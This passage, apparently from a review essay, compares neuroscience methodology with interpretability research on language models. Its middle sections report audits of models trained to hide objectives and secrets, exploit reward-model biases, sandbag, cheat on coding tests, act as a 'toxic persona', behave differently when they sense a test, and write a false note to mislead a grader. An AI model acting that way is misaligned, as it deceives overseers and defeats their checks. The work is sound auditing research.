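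Researchers can also train such a small network a hundred times and count how often each solution appears. This partly answers Krakauer's worry that scientists may never know how many other routes lead to the same behavior. The method is much less practical for a large language model, which costs too much to train repeatedly.

The premise that causal findings fall short of understanding is as strong for networks as for brains. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many researchers locate a component that affects a behavior and treat its location as an explanation. In one of their examples, researchers traced factual knowledge to the middle layers of a language model, but others found that knowing where a fact was didn't reliably show where to edit it. Easy interventions may make this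 mistake more common, because they produce so many causal findings.

Krakauer and colleagues also argued that scientists interpret neural results using concepts from behavioral work. This is only partly true of a model's features, since a researcher can recognize a Golden Gate Bridge feature from ordinary knowledge of bridges, without having studied the model's behavior. Psychological labels need more support. Williams and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying," which used a model's activity to tell true statements from false ones. Krakauer would probably call the title an example of the mereological fallacy, because it attributes knowledge to a part of the system.

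The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such methods often failed on new kinds of statements. They also argued that information in a network counts as a belief only if the network uses it to produce appropriate behavior. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new data sets and altered the information to see whether the model's outputs changed as expected. Calling the activity a belief required behavioral evidence, but researchers gathered that evidence after they had found the activity.

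Knowing a network's training objective is not always enough to explain what it does. For the addition networks, the objective gives a full account of Marr's computational level, because the researchers chose the task. A language model's initial objective is to predict the next token, which explains little about its ability to name capitals, just as natural selection explains little about how an owl finds a mouse. Vilas and colleagues add that a network's ability can be less interesting than it appears. A network that seems to recognize animals may have learned only which backgrounds tend to go with them, and testing it on animals in unusual places would help to reveal the difference.

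A chatbot has no habitat, which makes its natural behavior harder to define. Froemke doubted that the 2017 critique's test of natural behavior could apply to generalists such as mice, and a chatbot that answers questions about almost anything is an even broader generalist. Its training text or its conversations with users could substitute for a habitat, but the two can differ greatly.

The choice of text can change the results. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. Researchers can use any input, so they have to decide which inputs matter, and this gives them another reason to think about behavior early. Vilas and colleagues recommend testing explanations on both controlled prompts and the varied prompts that users write.

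### Two ways to begin

Some interpretability researchers choose a task and look for the circuit that performs it. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John", then intervened on attention heads to see which affected this difference. They found that some heads detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

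This is close to the order Krakauer recommends, although the initial study of behavior was fairly brief. Choosing the task gave the researchers a clear measure of success, but it also limited them to discovering what contributes to that task, much as the fly researchers who monitored one motor neuron could find only what influences the proboscis.

Other researchers extract features first. They train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activity over a large, varied collection of text, label the features, and use ablation or steering to find out what they do. Vilas and colleagues connect this work to Olah's proposal to study models "without a priori theories." The appeal is similar to that of Buzsáki's inside-out approach, since features might reveal categories nobody would have thought to test. But a label based on the text that activates a feature may not describe how the feature affects the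 output.

Vilas and colleagues also doubt that such work is free of theory. Researchers choose which components to analyze, which inputs to use and which changes in output to count as effects. The early search for meaning in single neurons relied on an assumption that turned out to be unreliable. Much of the research began with small networks, in the hope that the methods would later work on large ones. Poeppel and Adolfi, two of the paper's co-authors, had made similar objections to Buzsáki four years earlier.

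These are good reasons to state assumptions openly, but they don't show that a task has to come first. A researcher who begins with a task also makes assumptions, for example, that choosing between "Mary" and "John" depends on one mechanism.

The two approaches can also share their results. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits out of features from sparse autoencoders instead of whole attention heads. Researchers can extract these features first and look up the relevant ones once they have chosen a behavior to study. Krakauer thinks scientists should use a connectome in the same way. He told Rutt that starting from the wiring alone is like trying to work out what a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device for a simple job, will do. It helps to know the output, and a researcher studying an artificial network can find that out by running it.

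The order in which researchers collect features and behavioral data matters little, as long as they can easily return to either one. Krakauer's advice still helps them decide which of 100,000 features to study, because a well-described behavior can narrow the choice to a few dozen.

### How to study both at once

If going back is so easy, the proposal to study behavior and mechanism together should work especially well for networks. Vilas and colleagues base their version on Marr's three levels but add a fourth, between the algorithm and its implementation, which lists the basic operations and representations that the algorithm uses.

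They illustrate this with factual recall. A fact has a subject, a relation and an attribute, as in (France, capital, Paris), and the task is to supply a missing attribute. In one possible algorithm, the model separately adds points to words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together. It then adds up the points and chooses the word with the highest total. Suppose "France" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "wine," while "capital" adds 2 each to "Paris" and "Rome." "Paris" already has the highest total, 5 points, before any are added for the subject and relation together.

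The basic operation might be a key-value memory, which certain layers of a language model can implement. A "key" detects a pattern, such as a mention of France, and a paired "value" adds associated information. If this explanation is right, some weights will respond strongly to "France", and the weights paired with them will raise the scores of words related to France. An untrained network shouldn't have such pairs.

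Vilas and colleagues therefore want researchers to define the ability precisely, propose an algorithm and make predictions at every level. They also want severe tests, meaning ones that a wrong explanation would probably fail. Researchers can check whether a method can provide such a test by trying it on a system whose design they already know.

A defender of the behavior-first claim could agree with most of this, since the example begins by defining a task. But Vilas and colleagues also let researchers locate components first and revise the task definition afterwards. If a model recalled capitals and athletes' teams by different mechanisms, "factual recall" might need to be split, as memory was after research on H.M. The defender might answer that careful study of the model's errors would have revealed the split sooner, but that could happen only if the two mechanisms failed in different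 ways. The example also relies on results that others had already obtained, so it is better evidence that the framework can organize discoveries than that it leads to them.

Williams and colleagues call the division between behavioral and mechanistic research "at best, misleading." Interpretability researchers often justify looking inside a network by pointing out that many algorithms can produce the same outputs. Williams and colleagues accept this point but think it has led researchers to undervalue behavior. Behavioral studies can reveal new things to explain and describe them in detail. They can also help researchers choose between possible mechanisms, especially by testing unusual cases and looking for the errors a particular algorithm would make.

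On this view, a researcher who found a network that adds hours correctly would trace its circuits and also measure its confidence for different pairs of numbers. A defender of behavior-first research would agree, and could point out that Williams and colleagues say the search for a mechanism typically begins with identifying something to explain. But this requires less than a detailed behavioral decomposition, because they expect behavioral evidence to keep contributing throughout the search.

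Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true set of parts. When researchers give a sparse autoencoder more features, a broad feature may split into several narrow ones, and Williams and colleagues don't think either version has to be the correct one. The best choice may depend on whether someone wants to control the network's output or detect deception. A defender of putting behavior first could reply that researchers must then know what they want to explain before they can choose the parts. That is a good point, but a rough idea of the goal may be enough to start.

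The most detailed procedure comes from Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They propose a general principle about measurement and five more about the steps from an observation to an explanation. Researchers can apply these as six questions.

| Question | What a researcher could do |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on the method? | Repeat the analysis with another method or measure |
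| Is a neuron, a feature, a circuit or something else the right unit? | Look for the same effect at a neighboring level |
| Does the network use the information it contains? | Change the information and check later activity or behavior |
| What does the component do? | Test predictions that differ between rival accounts |
| How do the components depend on one another? | Disturb particular connections and measure the activity in between |
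| What stays the same in other conditions or networks? | Compare them, then reconsider the choice of unit |

A single study can address only some of these questions, and in any order. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to return to earlier questions as they learn more. For example, researchers who train several sparse autoencoders on the same network may find that individual features differ between autoencoders, while the broader space of activity the features cover is more consistent. This would give them reason to explain the behavior in terms of that space instead of single features.

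Hu and colleagues support their approach with a warning from neuroscience, where researchers once hoped that cells that respond to faces would explain how the brain recognizes them. Those researchers later had to ask how groups of cells share information, whether other brain areas use it and what computation it serves. Interpretability researchers went through much the same process with neurons that seemed to detect objects. Information that is easy to find may not affect behavior. In human vision, scientists can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people categorize the object.

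As this last example suggests, a defender of behavior-first research would object that none of the six questions is about whether researchers have described the behavior correctly. Hu and colleagues do say that researchers should specify what they want to explain, but they mention it while discussing how to choose the right unit. Adding a seventh question about the behavior, which researchers could also revisit, would improve the procedure and answer the objection without requiring a fixed order.

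All three papers argue for ways of working, but none tests whether researchers who follow its advice find better explanations. Someone could run such a test with networks by training one to have a known peculiarity, then giving identical copies to two groups and asking one to start with behavior and the other with features. Repeating this with many networks would provide the count of successes and failures that the 2017 critique lacked.

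## Can a network's internals reveal behavior that testing missed?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a somewhat similar experiment. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Such experiments are a good test of the reply that neural data can suggest hypotheses about behavior, because only the people who trained the model know what there is to find. As with the fly connectome, the test is whether internal evidence led to a new, correct prediction about behavior.

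### A model with a hidden objective

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that Marks's team first trained Haiku on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

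*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. But the teams had different kinds of access, so their success doesn't by itself show that looking inside the model was useful. Anyone who could search the training data for "reward model" had a good chance of finding the fictitious study without examining the network's activity or its behavior. A neuroscientist would have a similar advantage with a searchable text record of an animal's whole upbringing.

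Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the autoencoder was mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two with a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns a network's activity into a short text, and another turns the text back into activity. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activity accurately. The researchers trained this tool and a new sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't mention the study, then gave an auditing agent different combinations of tools.

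Agents with the natural language autoencoder could discover that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models without access to the model's training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward model bias. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and applied the natural language autoencoder to the answer. The resulting text described the chocolate as an example of a known bias.

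This is good evidence that internals can give an auditor information that the training data did not. But the agent had noticed the odd behavior first, and the tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found. It mostly helped them connect those behaviors to a common cause. The tool also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had some implicit knowledge of the documents. The choice of layer mattered too, since a version trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

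Access to more training data could even make the audit harder. Agents who could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents who could search all of it, because those with full access tended to assume that the problem came from later training and looked there. For agents limited to the first-stage text, a simple search worked so well that the natural language autoencoder added nothing.

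### Audits with and without internals

If internals are a good source of hypotheses, investigators who use them should find hidden behavior more often than investigators who only ask questions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on models that used a secret while denying they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender without admitting that it knew it. A smaller language model had to guess the secret.

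When the secret-keeping models were asked direct questions, the best methods used only inputs and outputs. The experimenters could start the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model finish it. They could also have the model write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy might not apply. These methods revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Internal methods, including sparse autoencoders, also helped in both cases, but less. No method worked well for finding the secret word with direct questions.

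Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, which leaves little trace of the secret in its activity. The internal methods helped more on ordinary questions, where the model had to use the secret to answer. Investigators had to know when to look, as they did in the zebrafish experiments. This gives the behavior-first claim some support.

The internal methods looked better in an earlier draft of the same work because the experimenters had trained the secret-word model only on conversations related to its secret. This training left traces in activity that had nothing to do with the task. When the experimenters added ten times as much unrelated conversation, the unrealistic advantage disappeared.

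In a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

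With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having a helper model write many fragments of text, which the audited model continued as if they were plain documents. Two other tools that used only inputs and outputs reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. On the models easiest to audit, five internal tools averaged 46.9 percent, against 40.2 percent for conversation alone. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, these tools made the agent slightly less successful than conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any group of models.

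Internal features did help the agent find one behavior. Some models expressed skepticism about proposals to regulate AI but not about regulation in other fields. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation alone, but features about government and regulation led it to ask questions that revealed it. The numbers below are for a model that learned the behavior from documents describing it.

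| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to describe another's activity | 14 |
| Many answers with prewritten beginnings | 15 |
| Many fragments to continue as plain text | 15 |

So the model's internals suggested a correct hypothesis about its behavior, and conversation confirmed it, but cleverer questions would have worked even better. None of the tools for examining internals helped reveal another behavior, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's messages revealed it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another, because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

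These averages can't show whether the two kinds of tool find the same hidden behaviors. Suppose questioning finds 50 of 100 behaviors and internal tools find 30. If all 30 are among the 50, the internal tools add nothing, but if none are, using both finds 80. So a method with a lower success rate can still be worth using. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and others in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

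Some of the internal tools failed because the agent didn't know how to use the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Agents also misread behavioral evidence. When transcripts showed a model growing increasingly enthusiastic, they mistook this for a tendency to agree with users.

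The results favor studying a model's outputs, though these outputs aren't the natural behavior that Krakauer and his co-authors wanted scientists to study. People don't normally ask a chatbot to write their half of a conversation. These methods are artificial but work well, like the ear molds in Hofman's experiment. They may work less well on a model whose faults emerged during ordinary training rather than being added on purpose. Internal methods may also work less well on such a model, because brief training on a narrow subject can leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

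### Rhymes and sums

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which nobody had hidden anything. Their method traces how features influence one another and the next word. In one experiment, they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

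The researchers expected the model to write one word at a time and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

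People already knew that the model could rhyme. The discovery was that it could choose a word in advance and write towards it, much as the recordings from monkeys revealed changes of mind within a known kind of decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They changed its activity to favor "mouse" instead of "rabbit", and this intervention worked about half the time.

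Behavioral evidence had already suggested that language models can plan in a general sense. *What's the plan?* (2026) points to 2023 experiments in which Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers. The models often wrote explanations that led to those answers, so the answers must have influenced the explanations before appearing in them. A tester could also look for planning in poems by ending the first line with either "stone" or "rock", which mean nearly the same thing but need different rhymes. If the early words of the next line differed consistently over many such pairs, the coming rhyme would probably be influencing them. But that experiment couldn't show that the planning happens at the line break.

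Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words, as in this couplet, in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

The researchers also studied how the model adds 36 and 59. Its explanation was the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Inside the network, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 while another computed that it ended in 5, and together these gave 95. The model's explanation was therefore a poor guide to how it produced the answer. This is not an objection to behavioral decomposition, which doesn't rely on subjects' accounts of how they did a task.

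A tester might tell the two methods apart by their mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but a model that gets the last digit right and the estimate wrong could also answer 105. A good model makes few mistakes on such easy sums, so a tester might need harder ones, and the model could use a different method on those.

The addition features led to a more surprising discovery, that the model also uses them in bibliographies, where few people testing its arithmetic would have thought to look. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 became active at a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and the model predicted the citation's year as 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues substituted a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

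Supporters of the first reply need results like this. Researchers found an unexpected use of a known ability by looking at where a feature was active, and the model's output changed as they predicted. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. Their examples, like the four in the 2017 critique, show what an approach can do but not how often it works.

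### Persona features as an early warning

It would be more useful to discover a dangerous behavior before it appears in tests. The best-known attempt to do this began with a discovery about behavior. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o further on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

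Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find out why, they compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after this training, using 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly.

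The most powerful feature was active mainly in quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. They proposed that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice then strengthens the villainous ones, along with their other habits.

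The models' output also supported this idea. After OpenAI's researchers rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the reasoning that some of them wrote out before answering included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona. A careful reader could have suspected personas from this text without examining any features, but researchers had to change a particular feature to show that it controls the behavior.

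Wang and colleagues then tested whether the feature could give early warning of misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad examples. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already become more active at 5 percent, when the models still scored 0 on the misalignment test.

A developer who saw this increase and predicted that more bad data would make the model malicious would have been right. But the increase doesn't show that the models with 5 percent bad data were already misbehaving in ways the test missed, since the feature may have to pass some threshold before it affects what a model writes. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a model is safe, though. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that a sample of 1,000 answers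 will contain no misbehavior.

The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. This model scored 0 on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that such models were more deceptive and more likely to undermine human oversight. So a feature that researchers had selected for one kind of misbehavior was also associated with another that their main test had missed. This would be stronger evidence that features can give early warnings if someone had seen the feature first and then predicted the deception.

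Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature with the help of questions that revealed a known misbehavior. When they ranked features using only the data from the extra training, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment could therefore have examined 100 features and become suspicious. But they would still have needed to measure a behavior to find out whether those features caused harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because researchers had already identified the misbehavior and could readily reproduce it.

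Two later studies made the persona explanation more convincing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns of activity before any misaligned model existed, and compared them with random ones. This helps answer the objection that "persona" merely describes models already known to be bad. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single features and got misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that a model trained without such stories should be harder to misalign, which is a new behavioral prediction.

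### Findings in system cards

Some developers now examine their models' internals before release and describe the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had tried sparse autoencoder features and other internal methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two investigations from that audit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the natural language autoencoder showed signs of "Russian" before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in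 the original language, and they later found such examples. The internal evidence led to a correct prediction about the training data, but the strange behavior was already visible without it.

Behavioral testing also came first in the other investigation. Researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its internal activity suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that more than on the tool, which is a more innocent explanation than a plan to deceive.

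A more worrying case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to use macros, which are shortcuts for running a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the natural language autoencoder's text described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had not written that itself. Anyone who read the code could have seen the macro and the false statement, so the internal evidence mainly concerned the motive. The same is true of the card for Mythos 5, where Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions and that its internal activity indicated it was aware they were wrong.

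Internals may be most useful for checking whether a test is measuring normal behavior. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will overstate how well it normally behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the natural language autoencoder indicated this awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, it mentioned being tested more often than the autoencoder detected it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

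*Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of another of Anthropic's cards, reports that suppressing the internal signs of test awareness made Opus 4.7 more deceptive, with a larger increase than in earlier models. Yet the model had mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1 percent of transcripts in the main behavioral audit.

This comes closest to finding behavior that ordinary testing had missed, but the suppression might have caused the deception in some other way. Researchers could check by making the tests more realistic, without directly altering the model's activity, and seeing whether deception increases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote eleven evaluations of Opus 4.6 in this way, and the internal signs of test awareness fell or stayed the same in every one. If deception rose as those signs fell, the internal evidence would have led to a correct prediction about behavior.

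### Do behavioral labels defeat the reply?

Labels such as "toxic persona" and "sarcasm" describe behavior. A defender of the behavior-first claim could therefore say that researchers relied on behavioral concepts all along, as the critique's fourth premise holds. The research would then be another example of Poeppel and Adolfi's implementation sandwich.

The objection is right that the words come from human concepts. Natural language autoencoders depend on those concepts even more than feature labels do, because their training starts with summaries that another language model wrote. This counts against Buzsáki's more radical hope for a new vocabulary.

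These descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of passages that Opus 4.6 had processed, and many of the details were false. For example, a description might correctly identify the topic as Korean history but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several neighboring tokens. Researchers can check claims about a passage against its text, but they can't do this for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Instead, they have to see whether the measurement changes as expected when they make the test more or less obvious.

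But the reply that neural data can suggest hypotheses doesn't require a new vocabulary, because a finding described in familiar terms can still be unexpected. Lindsey and colleagues needed to know what a rabbit is to label the "rabbit" feature, but they couldn't have predicted from their knowledge of rabbits or rhymes that the feature would become active before the line began.

Features can also show that a behavioral category is too broad. Wang and colleagues at first measured misalignment with a single score, but the variety of features they found prompted them to test for different kinds of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Another feature, for sarcasm in fiction, was more active in models trained on obviously bad advice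 than in models trained on subtly bad advice. The models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more absurd or satirical answers.

The evidence for this last connection is only suggestive, because it comes from one model per data set and the researchers' grading scheme already had a category for absurd answers. Even so, this is a small example of the kind of revision that followed research on H.M. Evidence from inside the system suggested that what researchers had treated as one behavior was more than one, and behavioral tests gave that division some support.

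## Do interventions on a network show what its parts do?

Wang and colleagues connected the toxic persona feature to misbehavior by changing the feature and reading the model's answers. Defenders of intervention can use artificial networks to show what their method can do at its best, which they have rarely been able to do in animals because comparable experiments are slow and the tools are crude.

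### One patching experiment, step by step

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool that lets people with no training in the field use activation patching on large language models. Its main example uses two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model reads a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and answers "Paris", and the tool saves the model's activity. In the second, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but at layer 20 the tool replaces the activity at one position with the activity it saved from the same layer at the word "Tower". The model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

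This shows that copying the activity was enough to change the answer for these two prompts. It doesn't show that layer 20 looks up where landmarks are, because by then the activity includes the results of all the earlier layers, and the lookup could have happened in any of them. One patch also can't show whether the model needs this activity to answer correctly, or whether copying it would work in a different sentence.

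Some of these gaps are easy to fill. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that copying activity from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one shows what is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way shows what the right answer depends on. If either of two parts can do the job alone, as with backup systems in brains, spoiling one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the job needs both parts, spoiling one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who copies in both directions can tell these cases apart.

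Choosing the prompts is harder. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching reveals only the parts that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the landmark, translating the sentence into Italian traces the language, and changing "city" to "country" traces which fact the model retrieves. If the prompts are about the countries that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, patching will miss any part that only registers that the answer should be a country. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". Choosing that prompt is much like choosing a control condition in psychology, and takes the kind of skill Krakauer and his co-authors wanted neuroscientists to value.

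### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a large effect with a sensible control can mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model to choose between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm, in questions about capitals. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random ones did almost nothing. The effect carried over to reworded and new questions. These results could have misled readers into calling the selected neurons the capital-city neurons.

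Yavuz then replaced the activity of the 12 neurons with their activity from questions about other capitals, and the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons' activity had been nearly the same for every question. The model depended on this steady signal, but there was no evidence that the signal was related to Paris.

A part is causally relevant to an answer if changing the part changes the answer. Its causal role is the operation it performs and the information it uses. Hu and colleagues make this distinction one of their principles. It matters in Yavuz's experiment because the 12 neurons were causally relevant, but their role may have been closer to powering a radio station than to presenting its programs.

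The same doubt applies to whole circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When they disabled the attention heads and larger blocks in a task's own circuit, accuracy fell about as much as when they disabled those in another task's circuit. The circuits shared most of their components, much as all three games on the microprocessor needed many of the same transistors. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks, but much less consistent within a task.

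Another of Yavuz's experiments comes closer to showing the role of particular neurons. The model had to answer a question about *The Lion King* by first identifying the hero, Simba, and then naming the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In one model, the same kind of patch produced the intermediate answer in 9 of 11 such questions, while patching random neurons never did. This is better evidence than a general drop in performance because the patch led to a particular wrong answer that Yavuz could predict. But copying activity from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

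### When other components compensate

The size of an effect can also mislead researchers about how much a part contributes. In the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, three main heads copy the remaining name into the answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John". Removing the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

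Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for such compensation in ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct next word's score with how much that score falls when they disrupt the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded what the head had added, so the damaged model gave the correct word a higher score than the intact model did.

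Perhaps 30 percent of this compensation came from a routine step that divides the network's activity by its overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division gives the remaining activity more weight. Rushing and Nanda doubted that the rest of the compensation would follow any simple rule. They also asked what the "true effect" of a head would be if the network compensated fully for its removal.

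More recent work suggests that much of the compensation is orderly after all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge whether statements were true, and located one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. Instead of only deleting the signal from these neurons, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component to the right answer usually followed a straight line:

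E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In the intact model the component contributes −0.5, so it opposes the right answer. When the signal disappears, it contributes 0.5. The answer regains a full point, but the component followed the same rule throughout and did not switch on to repair anything.

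Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights like the one in the example. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at three strengths, and these lines also predicted the results at strengths they had not yet tried. Still, the components already known to suppress answers may not account for all compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when researchers removed ten heads from a larger model, GPT-2 XL, 0.51 of the 0.97 points of compensation came from other components. Some of those may be counterweights too, but finding out would require varying the signal instead of deleting it.

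Compensation is a reason to do more interventions, and networks make this practical. Gong and colleagues removed the three main copying heads and measured how much more each of the other 141 heads then mattered. Ranking the heads by this increase placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. Ölveczky's team found the misleading effects of silencing in rats partly through a surgical accident, whereas a program can search a network systematically for hidden backups.

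Anyone who builds a circuit diagram from single patches also assumes that each part's effect stays the same when other parts change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that in idealized networks, patching one part at a time can fail to show whether this is true. They tested this assumption in the GPT-2 small circuit by changing a copying head together with a head that feeds into it. In a typical run, the copying head's effect changed by 2.62 percent of its usual size on average, and by about 17 percent in the worst combination. That is encouraging, but they held the copying head's output fixed, so they did not test whether the earlier head changes what the copying head copies.

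### Many explanations of one behavior

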